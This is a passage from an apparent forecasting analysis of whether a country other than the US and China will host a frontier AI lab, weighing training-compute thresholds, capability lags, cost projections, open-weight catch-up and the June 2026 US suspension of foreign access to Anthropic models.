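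| France | Mistral Large 4, Mistral | Oct 2026 | 49 | unpublished | about 1.8 × 10²⁵ | about 3.5% |

Some of these countries may have larger, undocumented training runs. Taiwan and Australia have no known run of this size. Taiwan's state-backed TAIDE models, for instance, build on Meta's Llama.

Cohere and AI21 Labs didn't publish token counts for their 2024 models, but both models almost certainly passed that year's hundredfold cut-off of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Cohere's Command R+ would reach it with 0.8 trillion training tokens and AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large with 0.9 trillion, and developers were routinely using several trillion by then.

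LG's EXAONE 4.0 used more than twice the compute of its EXAONE 3.5, but only the older model passes, because the largest known run grew tenfold in the seven months between them, as xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4. South Korea and Japan still qualify in early December 2026 only because their runs finished before that jump. Both will lose their status by the end of the month unless a newer run qualifies. Canada is harder to judge. Cohere's Command R+ stopped counting in April 2026, and its Command A of March 2025, which has 111 billion parameters, passes only if Cohere trained it on at least five to seven trillion tokens.

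Switzerland passes because two public universities trained Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. Under the definition in the 2023 list, they count as a frontier lab until September 2027, though few people would call them one.

France's pass relies on a rougher estimate. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, gives the number as 3,800. Such a chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit arithmetic, so with the lower count and the utilisation assumed for Grok 4:

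3,800 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.35 × 5.3 million seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate may be too high. With 49 billion active parameters, it implies about 60 trillion training tokens, four times as many as DeepSeek-V3 had. But Large 4 passes the test if it was trained on more than 17 trillion tokens, so France probably qualifies based on the public figures.

Mistral probably doesn't qualify on the true figures. If the largest run has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, it had reached 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP when Large 4 came out, and Mistral's run was about 0.5 per cent of that size. On the same assumption, Switzerland's Apertus would be almost exactly at the 1 per cent threshold, while China's Qwen3-Max would still pass at 2 per cent. Only the United States and China would then clearly pass the hundredfold test, with Switzerland too close to call.

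### What was already settled in 2023

The question of whether a third country would have a leading lab was already partly settled when Sempere posted it, and not only by Falcon 180B. Yandex had released YaLM 100B less than two years earlier, at 7 per cent of the size of the largest training run at the time. By that reading, Russia already had a leading lab when forecasting began, and so did Germany, through Aleph Alpha.

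Russia's result depends on whether a training run must be at least a hundredth of the largest when the question is asked or when the run took place. On the first reading, Russia's YaLM narrowly failed, at 0.9 per cent of GPT-4. Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, the same day as the list, and its largest version more than doubled the cut-off.

Israel had passed earlier with AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, which was about as large as GPT-3 when it was released in August 2021, and South Korea with HyperCLOVA, which was nearly half as large. Both countries dropped out in late summer 2023, when those models fell outside the two-year window. They qualified again in 2024, along with Canada and Japan. Of the eight countries with a question of their own, all but Taiwan, India and Australia had probably passed by the end of 2024. France had also passed, and would be a natural pick for the question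 about the EU.

Passing was a poor guide to the quality of the models. Falcon 180B scored 111.7 on the ECI, against 126.2 for the first version of GPT-4. The best models were improving by about six points a year at that time, which puts Falcon more than two years behind, although its training run was almost a fifth the size of GPT-4's. Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company Aramco, has no ECI score, yet Aramco had a leading lab by the tenfold compute test until March 2026.

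### The best model from a third country

Mistral has come closest by capability, and for a while France passed that test too. When Mistral Large 2 came out in July 2024, its ECI of 127.5 put it 3.5 to 4.8 months behind the frontier. That result depends on a small margin. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for nearly a year with 126.2, so a score 1.4 points lower would have put Mistral sixteen months behind. Mistral Medium 3 gives firmer evidence. It scored 135.3 in May 2025, which put it 8 to 10.5 months behind.

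Since then Mistral has fallen back. Mistral Medium 3.5, from April 2026, scored 142.5, slightly below OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. It was therefore sixteen months behind o1, or fifteen months behind the trend line. Even at the top of its 90 per cent interval, 145.3, it would be nearly thirteen months behind the trend. It is the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China in the September data, so no third country passed the capability test then.

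Mistral Large 4 could change this, but it came out in October and those data don't include a score for it. It would have needed an ECI of about 150 to be within twelve months of the front at launch, 7.5 points more than Medium 3.5 scored six months earlier. Mistral describes it as competitive with the strongest open models in the world and well ahead of any open-weight model from the United States or Europe. Matching the stronger Chinese open-weight models would be enough, since Kimi K2.6 reached 151 in April, but just beating Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra would not, since that model scored 143.1.

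Independent results so far are less favorable. Maier judged the model "mid-pack", and neither it nor Kimi K3 passed any of its attempts on Surge AI's tax benchmark. Artificial Analysis's *Mistral* page lists its Intelligence Index score as 26, the highest of any Mistral model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is selling it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Those customers may accept a model that is a year or more behind.

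## The case that the United States and China will stay alone at the front

Mistral was about four months behind the frontier in July 2024 and about fifteen months behind in April 2026. One explanation is the cost of keeping up. The largest training runs and the chip clusters they use grow several-fold a year, and only companies with enormous revenue or very rich backers can pay for them. Those companies then have the best models, which bring in more revenue to pay for more chips. Their models may soon speed up the research as well. If this explanation is right, labs outside the United States and China will keep falling further behind.

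The consultancy BCG (2026) comes close to making this case. It calls the United States and China the AI superpowers, and thinks most other countries should worry about reliable access to AI rather than about supplying it. It ranked countries by total resources, without adjusting for population or wealth, because it regards competition in supplying AI as "largely a function of scale". Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also puts the two countries "far ahead of everyone else", but it is describing the present. Neither source forecasts 2045, so applying the argument to that year means extending it by nearly two decades.

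According to public figures, France and Switzerland already pass the hundredfold compute test, so the view that the United States and China will stay alone at the front is already wrong by that test. The view is worth defending only for the capability test or the tenfold compute test.

### Larger runs and larger clusters

The computing power used to train the top language models has grown fivefold a year, but the cost of training them has grown by only about 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Better chips explain most of the difference. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 is just over five.

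The largest data centres have grown almost as fast. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or slightly more than tripled each year. The record has risen from about 80,000 H100-equivalents then to 1.5 million at Colossus 2 now. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecasts that Microsoft's Fairwater will cost more than $100 billion when complete.

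A big data centre outside the United States and China doesn't necessarily help a local lab. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is building a site that OpenAI will use and that should reach 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than any site has today.

### Who can pay

The top American technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, against $63 billion for their Chinese counterparts, and BCG expects the American figure to pass $800 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five American labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because outsiders do not know how their parent companies divide up their chips.

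Mistral trained Large 4 on about 4,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s. That is less than 2 per cent of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had at the end of 2025. No lab puts all its chips into one run, so the comparison is a little unfair to Mistral, but a fairer one would still show a large gap.

The American labs increasingly buy their chips with revenue from customers. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to You and Bye. They describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes better AI. Most other dedicated model developers, including Mistral, had annual revenue of less than $1 billion at last count. Epoch AI found in October that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI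 as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

One deal shows how the loop can push out a weaker lab. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1, for a time the world's largest AI data centre, and made the largest known training run. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), SpaceXAI agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025, but it had the customers to justify the price. The hourly price of AI chips also rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, which hurts small labs without such customers most.

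But the loop hasn't stopped the leading labs from changing places. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July 2026. That put it ahead of OpenAI, although differences in accounting make Anthropic's figure look somewhat larger by comparison. So a lab can catch up from well behind in a few years if it has the right product and someone will supply the chips. Amazon and Google supplied most of Anthropic's chips.

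China fits the argument less well. The best Chinese models are within a year of the front, although Chinese labs would have dropped out along with Mistral if revenue decided everything. Their computing capacity is also modest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Chinese labs stay close partly because catching up is cheap. They also have a large home market where American models are either unavailable or politically suspect and foreign cloud companies have almost no share.

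A lab in Seoul or Paris has no such protection and has to compete with both the best American models and much cheaper Chinese ones. According to BCG, the top Chinese model cost $1.71 per million tokens in May 2026, while the top American one cost $11.25. The case for two leading countries, rather than one, therefore depends both on scale and on China's market staying large and separate.

### What entry would cost by 2030

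Nobody has published the cost of the largest training run of 2026, so a projection has to start from Grok 4. *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*, by techyes, cites an Epoch AI estimate of around $490 million. That is below the $800 million it would cost to rent the chips at $2 an hour, because such estimates usually count the owner's hardware and energy but leave out a cloud company's margin. In Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, the most expensive run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. The database contains no billion-dollar run, though someone may have made one.

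The table gives the price each July at three growth rates, assuming that costs have kept rising since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. The highest, 3.5 times a year, is the current trend for top language models. The middle one, 2.4 times, comes from an older estimate for large models in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The lowest, 1.7 times, is the recent growth rate of the hyperscalers' capital spending. A run's cost is proportional to its size.

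| Yearly growth in cost | Run ($ million) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | Largest | 1,700 | 6,000 | 21,000 | 74,000 | 260,000 |
| | Passes tenfold test | 170 | 600 | 2,100 | 7,400 | 26,000 |
| | Passes hundredfold test | 17 | 60 | 210 | 740 | 2,600 |
| 2.4× | Largest | 1,200 | 2,800 | 6,800 | 16,000 | 39,000 |
| | Passes tenfold test | 120 | 280 | 680 | 1,600 | 3,900 |
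| | Passes hundredfold test | 12 | 28 | 68 | 160 | 390 |
| 1.7× | Largest | 830 | 1,400 | 2,400 | 4,100 | 7,000 |
| | Passes tenfold test | 83 | 140 | 240 | 410 | 700 |
| | Passes hundredfold test | 8 | 14 | 24 | 41 | 70 |

These prices are for one successful run. By Denain and Wu's figures, all research computing costs four to ten times as much. In addition to salaries, a lab that passed the hundredfold test in 2030 would therefore spend roughly $10 billion to $26 billion on research computing at the highest growth rate, $1.6 billion to $3.9 billion at the middle rate and $280 million to $700 million at the lowest.

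Suppose a mid-sized state spends $10 billion a year on all research, a round number chosen for illustration. At the highest rate, a lab that just passed the hundredfold test would need at least that whole budget, and possibly more than twice as much. It would need between a sixth and two fifths of the budget at the middle rate, and 3 to 7 per cent at the lowest. Passing the tenfold test costs ten times as much, so a lab that just passed it would need one and a half to four times the budget at the middle rate, and 28 to 70 per cent of it even at the lowest.

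The European Union has more to spend. Its InvestAI programme is meant to deploy €200 billion over several years, which could pay for a lab of that kind at the middle rate. But BCG projects that American hyperscalers will invest more than three times that sum in 2026 alone.

The argument from cost is good for the tenfold test. It is weak for the hundredfold test unless the current trend lasts until 2030. The standard in the 2023 question list is even easier to meet, because a country needs a leading lab in only one year, and the cheapest year is now. A qualifying training run costs perhaps $17 million today, but if costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a government that waits until 2030 will pay 150 times as much.

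### Why the growth has to slow

The figures at the end of the table's top row are hard to believe. If the final training run accounts for a tenth of a lab's spending on research computing, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, a company with a $260 billion run would spend $2.6 trillion on research computing.

Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion from the supply of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so if both leading labs grow at OpenAI's rate, their share rises by a third each year:

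share after t years = share now × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

Starting from 20 per cent, the two labs' share of total supply doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five. After that, they can't grow much faster than total supply. Five labs growing this fast would reach that limit sooner.

Total supply could in theory speed up, but the computing power of newly sold chips is now growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. For supply to grow fourfold a year while chips improve by 49 per cent, the industry would have to raise its spending about 2.7-fold annually. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI suggests for 2027, spending would reach some $20 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world economy. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

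Growth in training compute also faces nearer limits. Labs have made their training runs about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. If that trend continues, the leading labs will reach the limit around 2027. Annual growth would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless labs added chips faster to compensate. Epoch AI also projected that, from the third quarter of 2026, the five big hyperscalers would invest more than their operations bring in. They can borrow, though, and Epoch AI's August case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

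A slowdown would make entry cheaper than in the table's top rows, but it wouldn't necessarily make chips easier to get. If a few labs use most of the world's supply by 2030, less will be left to rent than now. Still, a spending race that has to slow around 2030 can't by itself keep other countries out until 2045. For that, the leaders would need an advantage that keeps growing after their budgets level off.

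### Research done by AI

AI that does AI research could be that advantage. A lab can use its best model internally before anyone else has it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and it has the chips to test the ideas the model produces. A latecomer can buy access to released models, but a government can interrupt that access. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released a new model to the public, the US government told it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. BCG notes that, in practice, Anthropic had to suspend the model for every customer.

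The leading labs take the prospect seriously. Chief scientists and co-founders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement, reprinted by Jack Clark, saying that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has described the industry's record capital spending as essentially a bet on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, according to Sina Finance's *Google DeepMind executive* (2026). OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

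It is less clear whether any of this has sped up progress, and Google DeepMind has given two different answers. In October its safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant speed-up, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The report attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. On 29 November the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs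 on its own.

Both could be true, because AI can help a lab release models more often without increasing its total progress each year. Google released three more Gemini 4 models in the five weeks after Argon. But the October finding rests on measurements, so it should count for more than a remark in an interview. The evidence so far is that AI has changed how Google DeepMind's researchers work more than it has changed how fast the lab advances.

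The capability test measures a lab's lag in months, so it would be slow to detect a real speed-up. The gap in ECI points would show one much sooner. Suppose a lab is twelve months, or 14 points, behind when the leader's progress doubles to 28 points a year and the lab's own stays at 14. A year later the lab is 28 points behind, but it has just reached the score the leader had when the speed-up began, so it is still twelve months behind and still passes the test. After that, its lag grows by six months every year.

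### Evidence that would count against the view

The clearest evidence against this case would be a lab outside the two countries that passes the capability test with several models in a row, since one pass could be luck. To pass in September 2027, a model must at least match the best model of September 2026, which in Epoch AI's data was Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. That is 20 points above Mistral Medium 3.5, from April 2026. Mistral, or any lab starting from its position, would have to gain those 20 points in seventeen months, which is about the frontier's recent pace or slightly faster.

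Revenue could show a change earlier. BCG puts Mistral's revenue in early 2026 at about 2 per cent of OpenAI's. If a third-country lab's revenue grew faster than the leaders' for two or three years, the loop would be working for it too. The argument could also weaken without a newcomer. If Chinese labs stay within a year of the front for several more years on a tenth of the revenue, then money matters less than the argument assumes. If China instead fell more than a year behind for good, the view would be wrong because the United States would be alone at the front.

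## The case that other countries can catch up cheaply

China's leading labs have stayed within a year of the frontier on about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. If a lead in AI is that hard to keep, a lab in a third country could catch up the same way. It could spend less than the leaders did, because a model of any given quality takes less computing to build each year, and a newcomer can use other labs' published methods, their open weights and even their models' answers.

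### Less computing for the same result

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that better algorithms and data cut the computing needed for a fixed level of ability about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Other estimates vary just as widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that come to three- or fourfold a year. One of these, from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), is based on the cost of running models instead of training them. It takes the fall in the prices of open-weight models and divides out the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached some level of ability with less training compute than any before them. A follower would want to imitate these models, but there are few of them,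 so the estimate is rough.

DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used less than a sixth of its estimated training compute. If the two models were equally capable, the compute needed to reach that level would have fallen nearly threefold a year. DeepSeek-V3 was the better model, so the true rate was higher.

A follower gains from this and from the growth of the leaders' own runs. If it aims to match the leader's model from some time ago, it needs roughly:

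follower's compute = leader's compute now ÷ (yearly growth × yearly efficiency gain)^(lag in years)

If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves tenfold a year, a follower one year behind needs a fiftieth of the leader's current compute. Across Epoch AI's interval for efficiency, that share ranges from a tenth to a 250th. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 2 per cent of Grok 4's compute, which is within the range. Its share would still be within the range if the largest training run had kept growing at the usual rate until V4-Pro came out in April 2026.

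The formula assumes the follower gets the whole efficiency gain, which is doubtful. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain comes from better data, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Some improvements also save a larger share of compute in larger runs. In experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, switching from an older network design to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in tiny runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That is well below tenfold, though it may leave out gains from post-training.

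### Published methods and free models

A newcomer can often copy an idea in much less time than it took to find. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, although Google DeepMind had published few details by then. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute.

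Open releases make copying even easier. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes how Moonshot published K3's weights, its code and some of the software Moonshot used for training.

Adapting an open-weight model costs far less than training one from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the computing used to develop two models with 70 billion parameters each. Switzerland's Apertus, trained from scratch, took about 6 million chip-hours. A version of SEA-LION, a Singaporean family of models for Southeast Asian languages, was adapted from Meta's Llama and took about 76,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $12 million for Apertus and $150,000 for SEA-LION.

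### Learning from a stronger model

DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's answers. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9 per cent, so there is a limit to how much a small model can learn this way.

Distillation needs little data by the standards of AI training. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It works better for narrow skills than for broad ability, and a lab still needs to do its own large-scale reinforcement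 learning to get strong reasoning.

Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much distillation helped Kimi K3. The blogger thezvi calls the model "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that any contribution was small, because Moonshot had solved many of the same engineering problems as the American labs.

### How DeepSeek caught up

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his Chinese hedge fund. The company released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for China after the United States banned exports of stronger ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. The chip-hour figure is plausible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculated from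 general formulas that such a model should take about 2.5 million.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They gave the base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, without showing it how to reason. This alone raised an early version's AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. They then added other kinds of training to make the model's output readable and the model more generally useful.

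State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports that the finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, against 79.2 for o1, and was also slightly ahead on another mathematics test and a programming test. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Investors sold technology shares, worried that cheap models would threaten Nvidia and other leading companies.

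In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek also denied that R1's success depended on rivals' outputs. For comparison, Sam Altman has said that OpenAI's foundational model cost "much more" than $100 million, according to Parameter's *DeepSeek claims AI model training cost just $294,000, far below US rivals*.

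These figures cover only the training itself, not salaries. The V3 report's figure excludes earlier research and experiments with designs and data, and DeepSeek did preparatory work for R1 on separate chips. If DeepSeek's research computing was four to ten times the cost of its final run, as at the three companies Denain and Wu examined, V3 cost $22 million to $56 million in computing. Even the higher figure is about 1 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

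R1 came close to parity on benchmarks but not in everyday work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They also found it 12 points behind the first o1 model on a combined reasoning score, where the best model of that period scored 100. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025.

### How far open-weight models trail

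The best open-weight model is the best free starting point for a newcomer, so the cost of catching up depends heavily on how far it trails the best closed models. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by four months on average from January to May 2026, up from its estimate of three months for 2023 to October 2025. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch took the open model with the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better.

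That rule is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in 5 per cent of statistical resamples. Requiring the open model to have a higher ECI raises the lag to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compares them on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. For each score, it counts the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Some of the private results may exaggerate the gap, because outside companies often run the open models for these tests and may run them badly, and because OpenAI had access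 to most of the FrontierMath problems.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks chosen in advance, two of them not public. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with American models about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 scored 97 per cent on a public mathematics test, compared with 100 for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private programming test, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

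Analysts disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. The WeirdML team found that it was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three periods, each with its own benchmarks, and found that the time open models took to catch up halved with each new period, reaching five to six months in the latest. But they measured the time to match the first closed model of each period, and closed labs had released better models by then.

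Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the US in July 2026. Interconnects put the gap at three to five months, and thezvi guessed six. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute describing it as "a matter of weeks", but that is hard to reconcile with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 on the index by mid-September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, about nine points above K3.

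Even a lag of eight to ten months is within the twelve months that the capability test allows. A lab in any country that worked quickly could therefore pass by slightly improving the best open-weight model.

### New labs at the front

At least six labs founded since 2022 have passed one of the tests within two years.

| Lab | Country | Founded | Model | Time taken | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
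| Inflection AI | US | Mar 2022 | Inflection-1, June 2023 | 15 months | Hundredfold |
| 01.AI | China | 2023 | Yi-34B, Nov 2023 | under a year | Hundredfold |
| xAI | US | Mar 2023 | Grok-2, Aug 2024 | 17 months | Tenfold, capability |
| Mistral | France | Apr 2023 | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 15 months | Tenfold, capability |
| DeepSeek | China | July 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 17 months | Hundredfold, capability |
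| Thinking Machines | US | Feb 2025 | Inkling series, mid-2026 | about 18 months | Capability |

xAI went on to make the largest known training run in the world, for Grok 3, before its second birthday. Forecasters still expect such cases to be rare. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024), 33 of them gave a 45 per cent chance to two or three new labs and 40 per cent to one or none.

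Five of the six are American or Chinese, most likely because their founders had experienced colleagues and large sums of money nearby. People from OpenAI started Thinking Machines, and former Google DeepMind researchers helped found Inflection and xAI. Mistral also fits the pattern, because its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, which both had research teams in Paris.

ChatGPT came out a month after the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe in *Beyond DeepSeek* how Chinese developers scrambled to respond. Know-how then spread quickly because Chinese labs poach each other's staff, as *High stakes for nations in the great AI race* notes. Few other countries have enough labs for this to happen. The record therefore shows that a new lab can reach the frontier quickly, but mostly in countries that already have other labs.

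### The rising price of staying close

A follower one year behind may need only a fiftieth of the leader's compute, but if the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the follower's must grow as fast to stay a year behind. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. DeepSeek has tried to get by with slower growth. Its V4-Pro used about three times as much training compute as V3, released sixteen months earlier, and DeepSeek now seems further behind than it was with R1.

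Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A lab that learns a rival's method on the day of release still needs perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival keeps improving in the meantime. The leading labs can also copy open research. MiniMax and Z.ai have still had to pay for their own experiments, even with access to published methods.

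### Relying on other labs' models

A lab that adapts an open-weight model may not know how to train one from scratch. That is a minor problem for a government that only wants a good model in its own language, but a serious one if developers stop releasing new weights. K3, for example, is already nine to ten months behind the frontier. If no better open model came out, a lab relying on K3 would fail the capability test by March 2027 unless it could improve the model itself.

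Labs sometimes change their minds about publishing weights. Meta championed open models in 2024 and then moved towards closed ones. Alibaba also leaned towards closed releases in early 2026, but in July it announced open weights for Qwen 3.8. That same month, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI. The supply of open models looks secure for now, but it depends largely on one government and a handful of companies. Closed labs can also limit distillation by keeping their strongest models for internal use or selected customers.

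### Evidence that would settle it

The best evidence that other countries can catch up cheaply would be a lab in a third country that trained its models from scratch and published enough detail for others to confirm this. Its models would also need to stay within twelve months of the leading ones for several releases, on both private and public benchmarks.

Mistral Large 4 is the closest thing so far to a test of whether other countries can catch up cheaply. By a rough estimate, its training run used nearly twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. If published methods and a modest amount of computing were enough, it should be at least as good as DeepSeek's model, but its early independent results were middling. If an ECI score confirms those results, the problem is probably Mistral's data, its post-training or the skill of its staff, which are harder to copy from a paper, rather than the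 size of its training runs.

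## The case that governments will pay for a lab, alone or together

Mistral's backers expect a return on their money, but a government might pay for a lab without expecting one, as it pays for an army, if it thinks the country would be less safe or less independent without the lab. Governments have had a good reason to think so since June 2026, when the United States cut foreigners off from two of the best AI models.

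### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

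The dispute was about cybersecurity, and allies had no part in it. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June it relaxed the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

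Foreign users lost less than people feared. They could still use Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose Pro version is within a point of Fable 5 on the ECI. There may have been an earlier case in April, when the European Commission needed American permission to use the first Mythos model, according to TeckNexus' trade article *Anthropic Mythos Model*. Chinese labs can't cut anyone off from a model whose weights they have already published, but they could choose not to publish the next one.

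Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying too much on a few American providers, Fortune reported. A European Commission spokesman told Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists politicians as far apart politically as Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders among those calling for AI sovereignty. But Euronews (2026) reported that European governments were far from agreeing on how much to spend.

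In the following weeks, governments mostly tried to keep their access to American AI. At a G7 lunch, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada backed the idea but that nothing binding came of it. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains that France had at first opposed joining. Brookings notes that Japan and South Korea had joined earlier.

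### Other reasons to pay

The military argument for funding a lab goes beyond the fear of losing a useful product. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that if the best AI systems give their owners a decisive military and economic advantage, a country must either own such a system or live at the mercy of those who do. A government that doubts that AI will give such an advantage has much less reason to pay.

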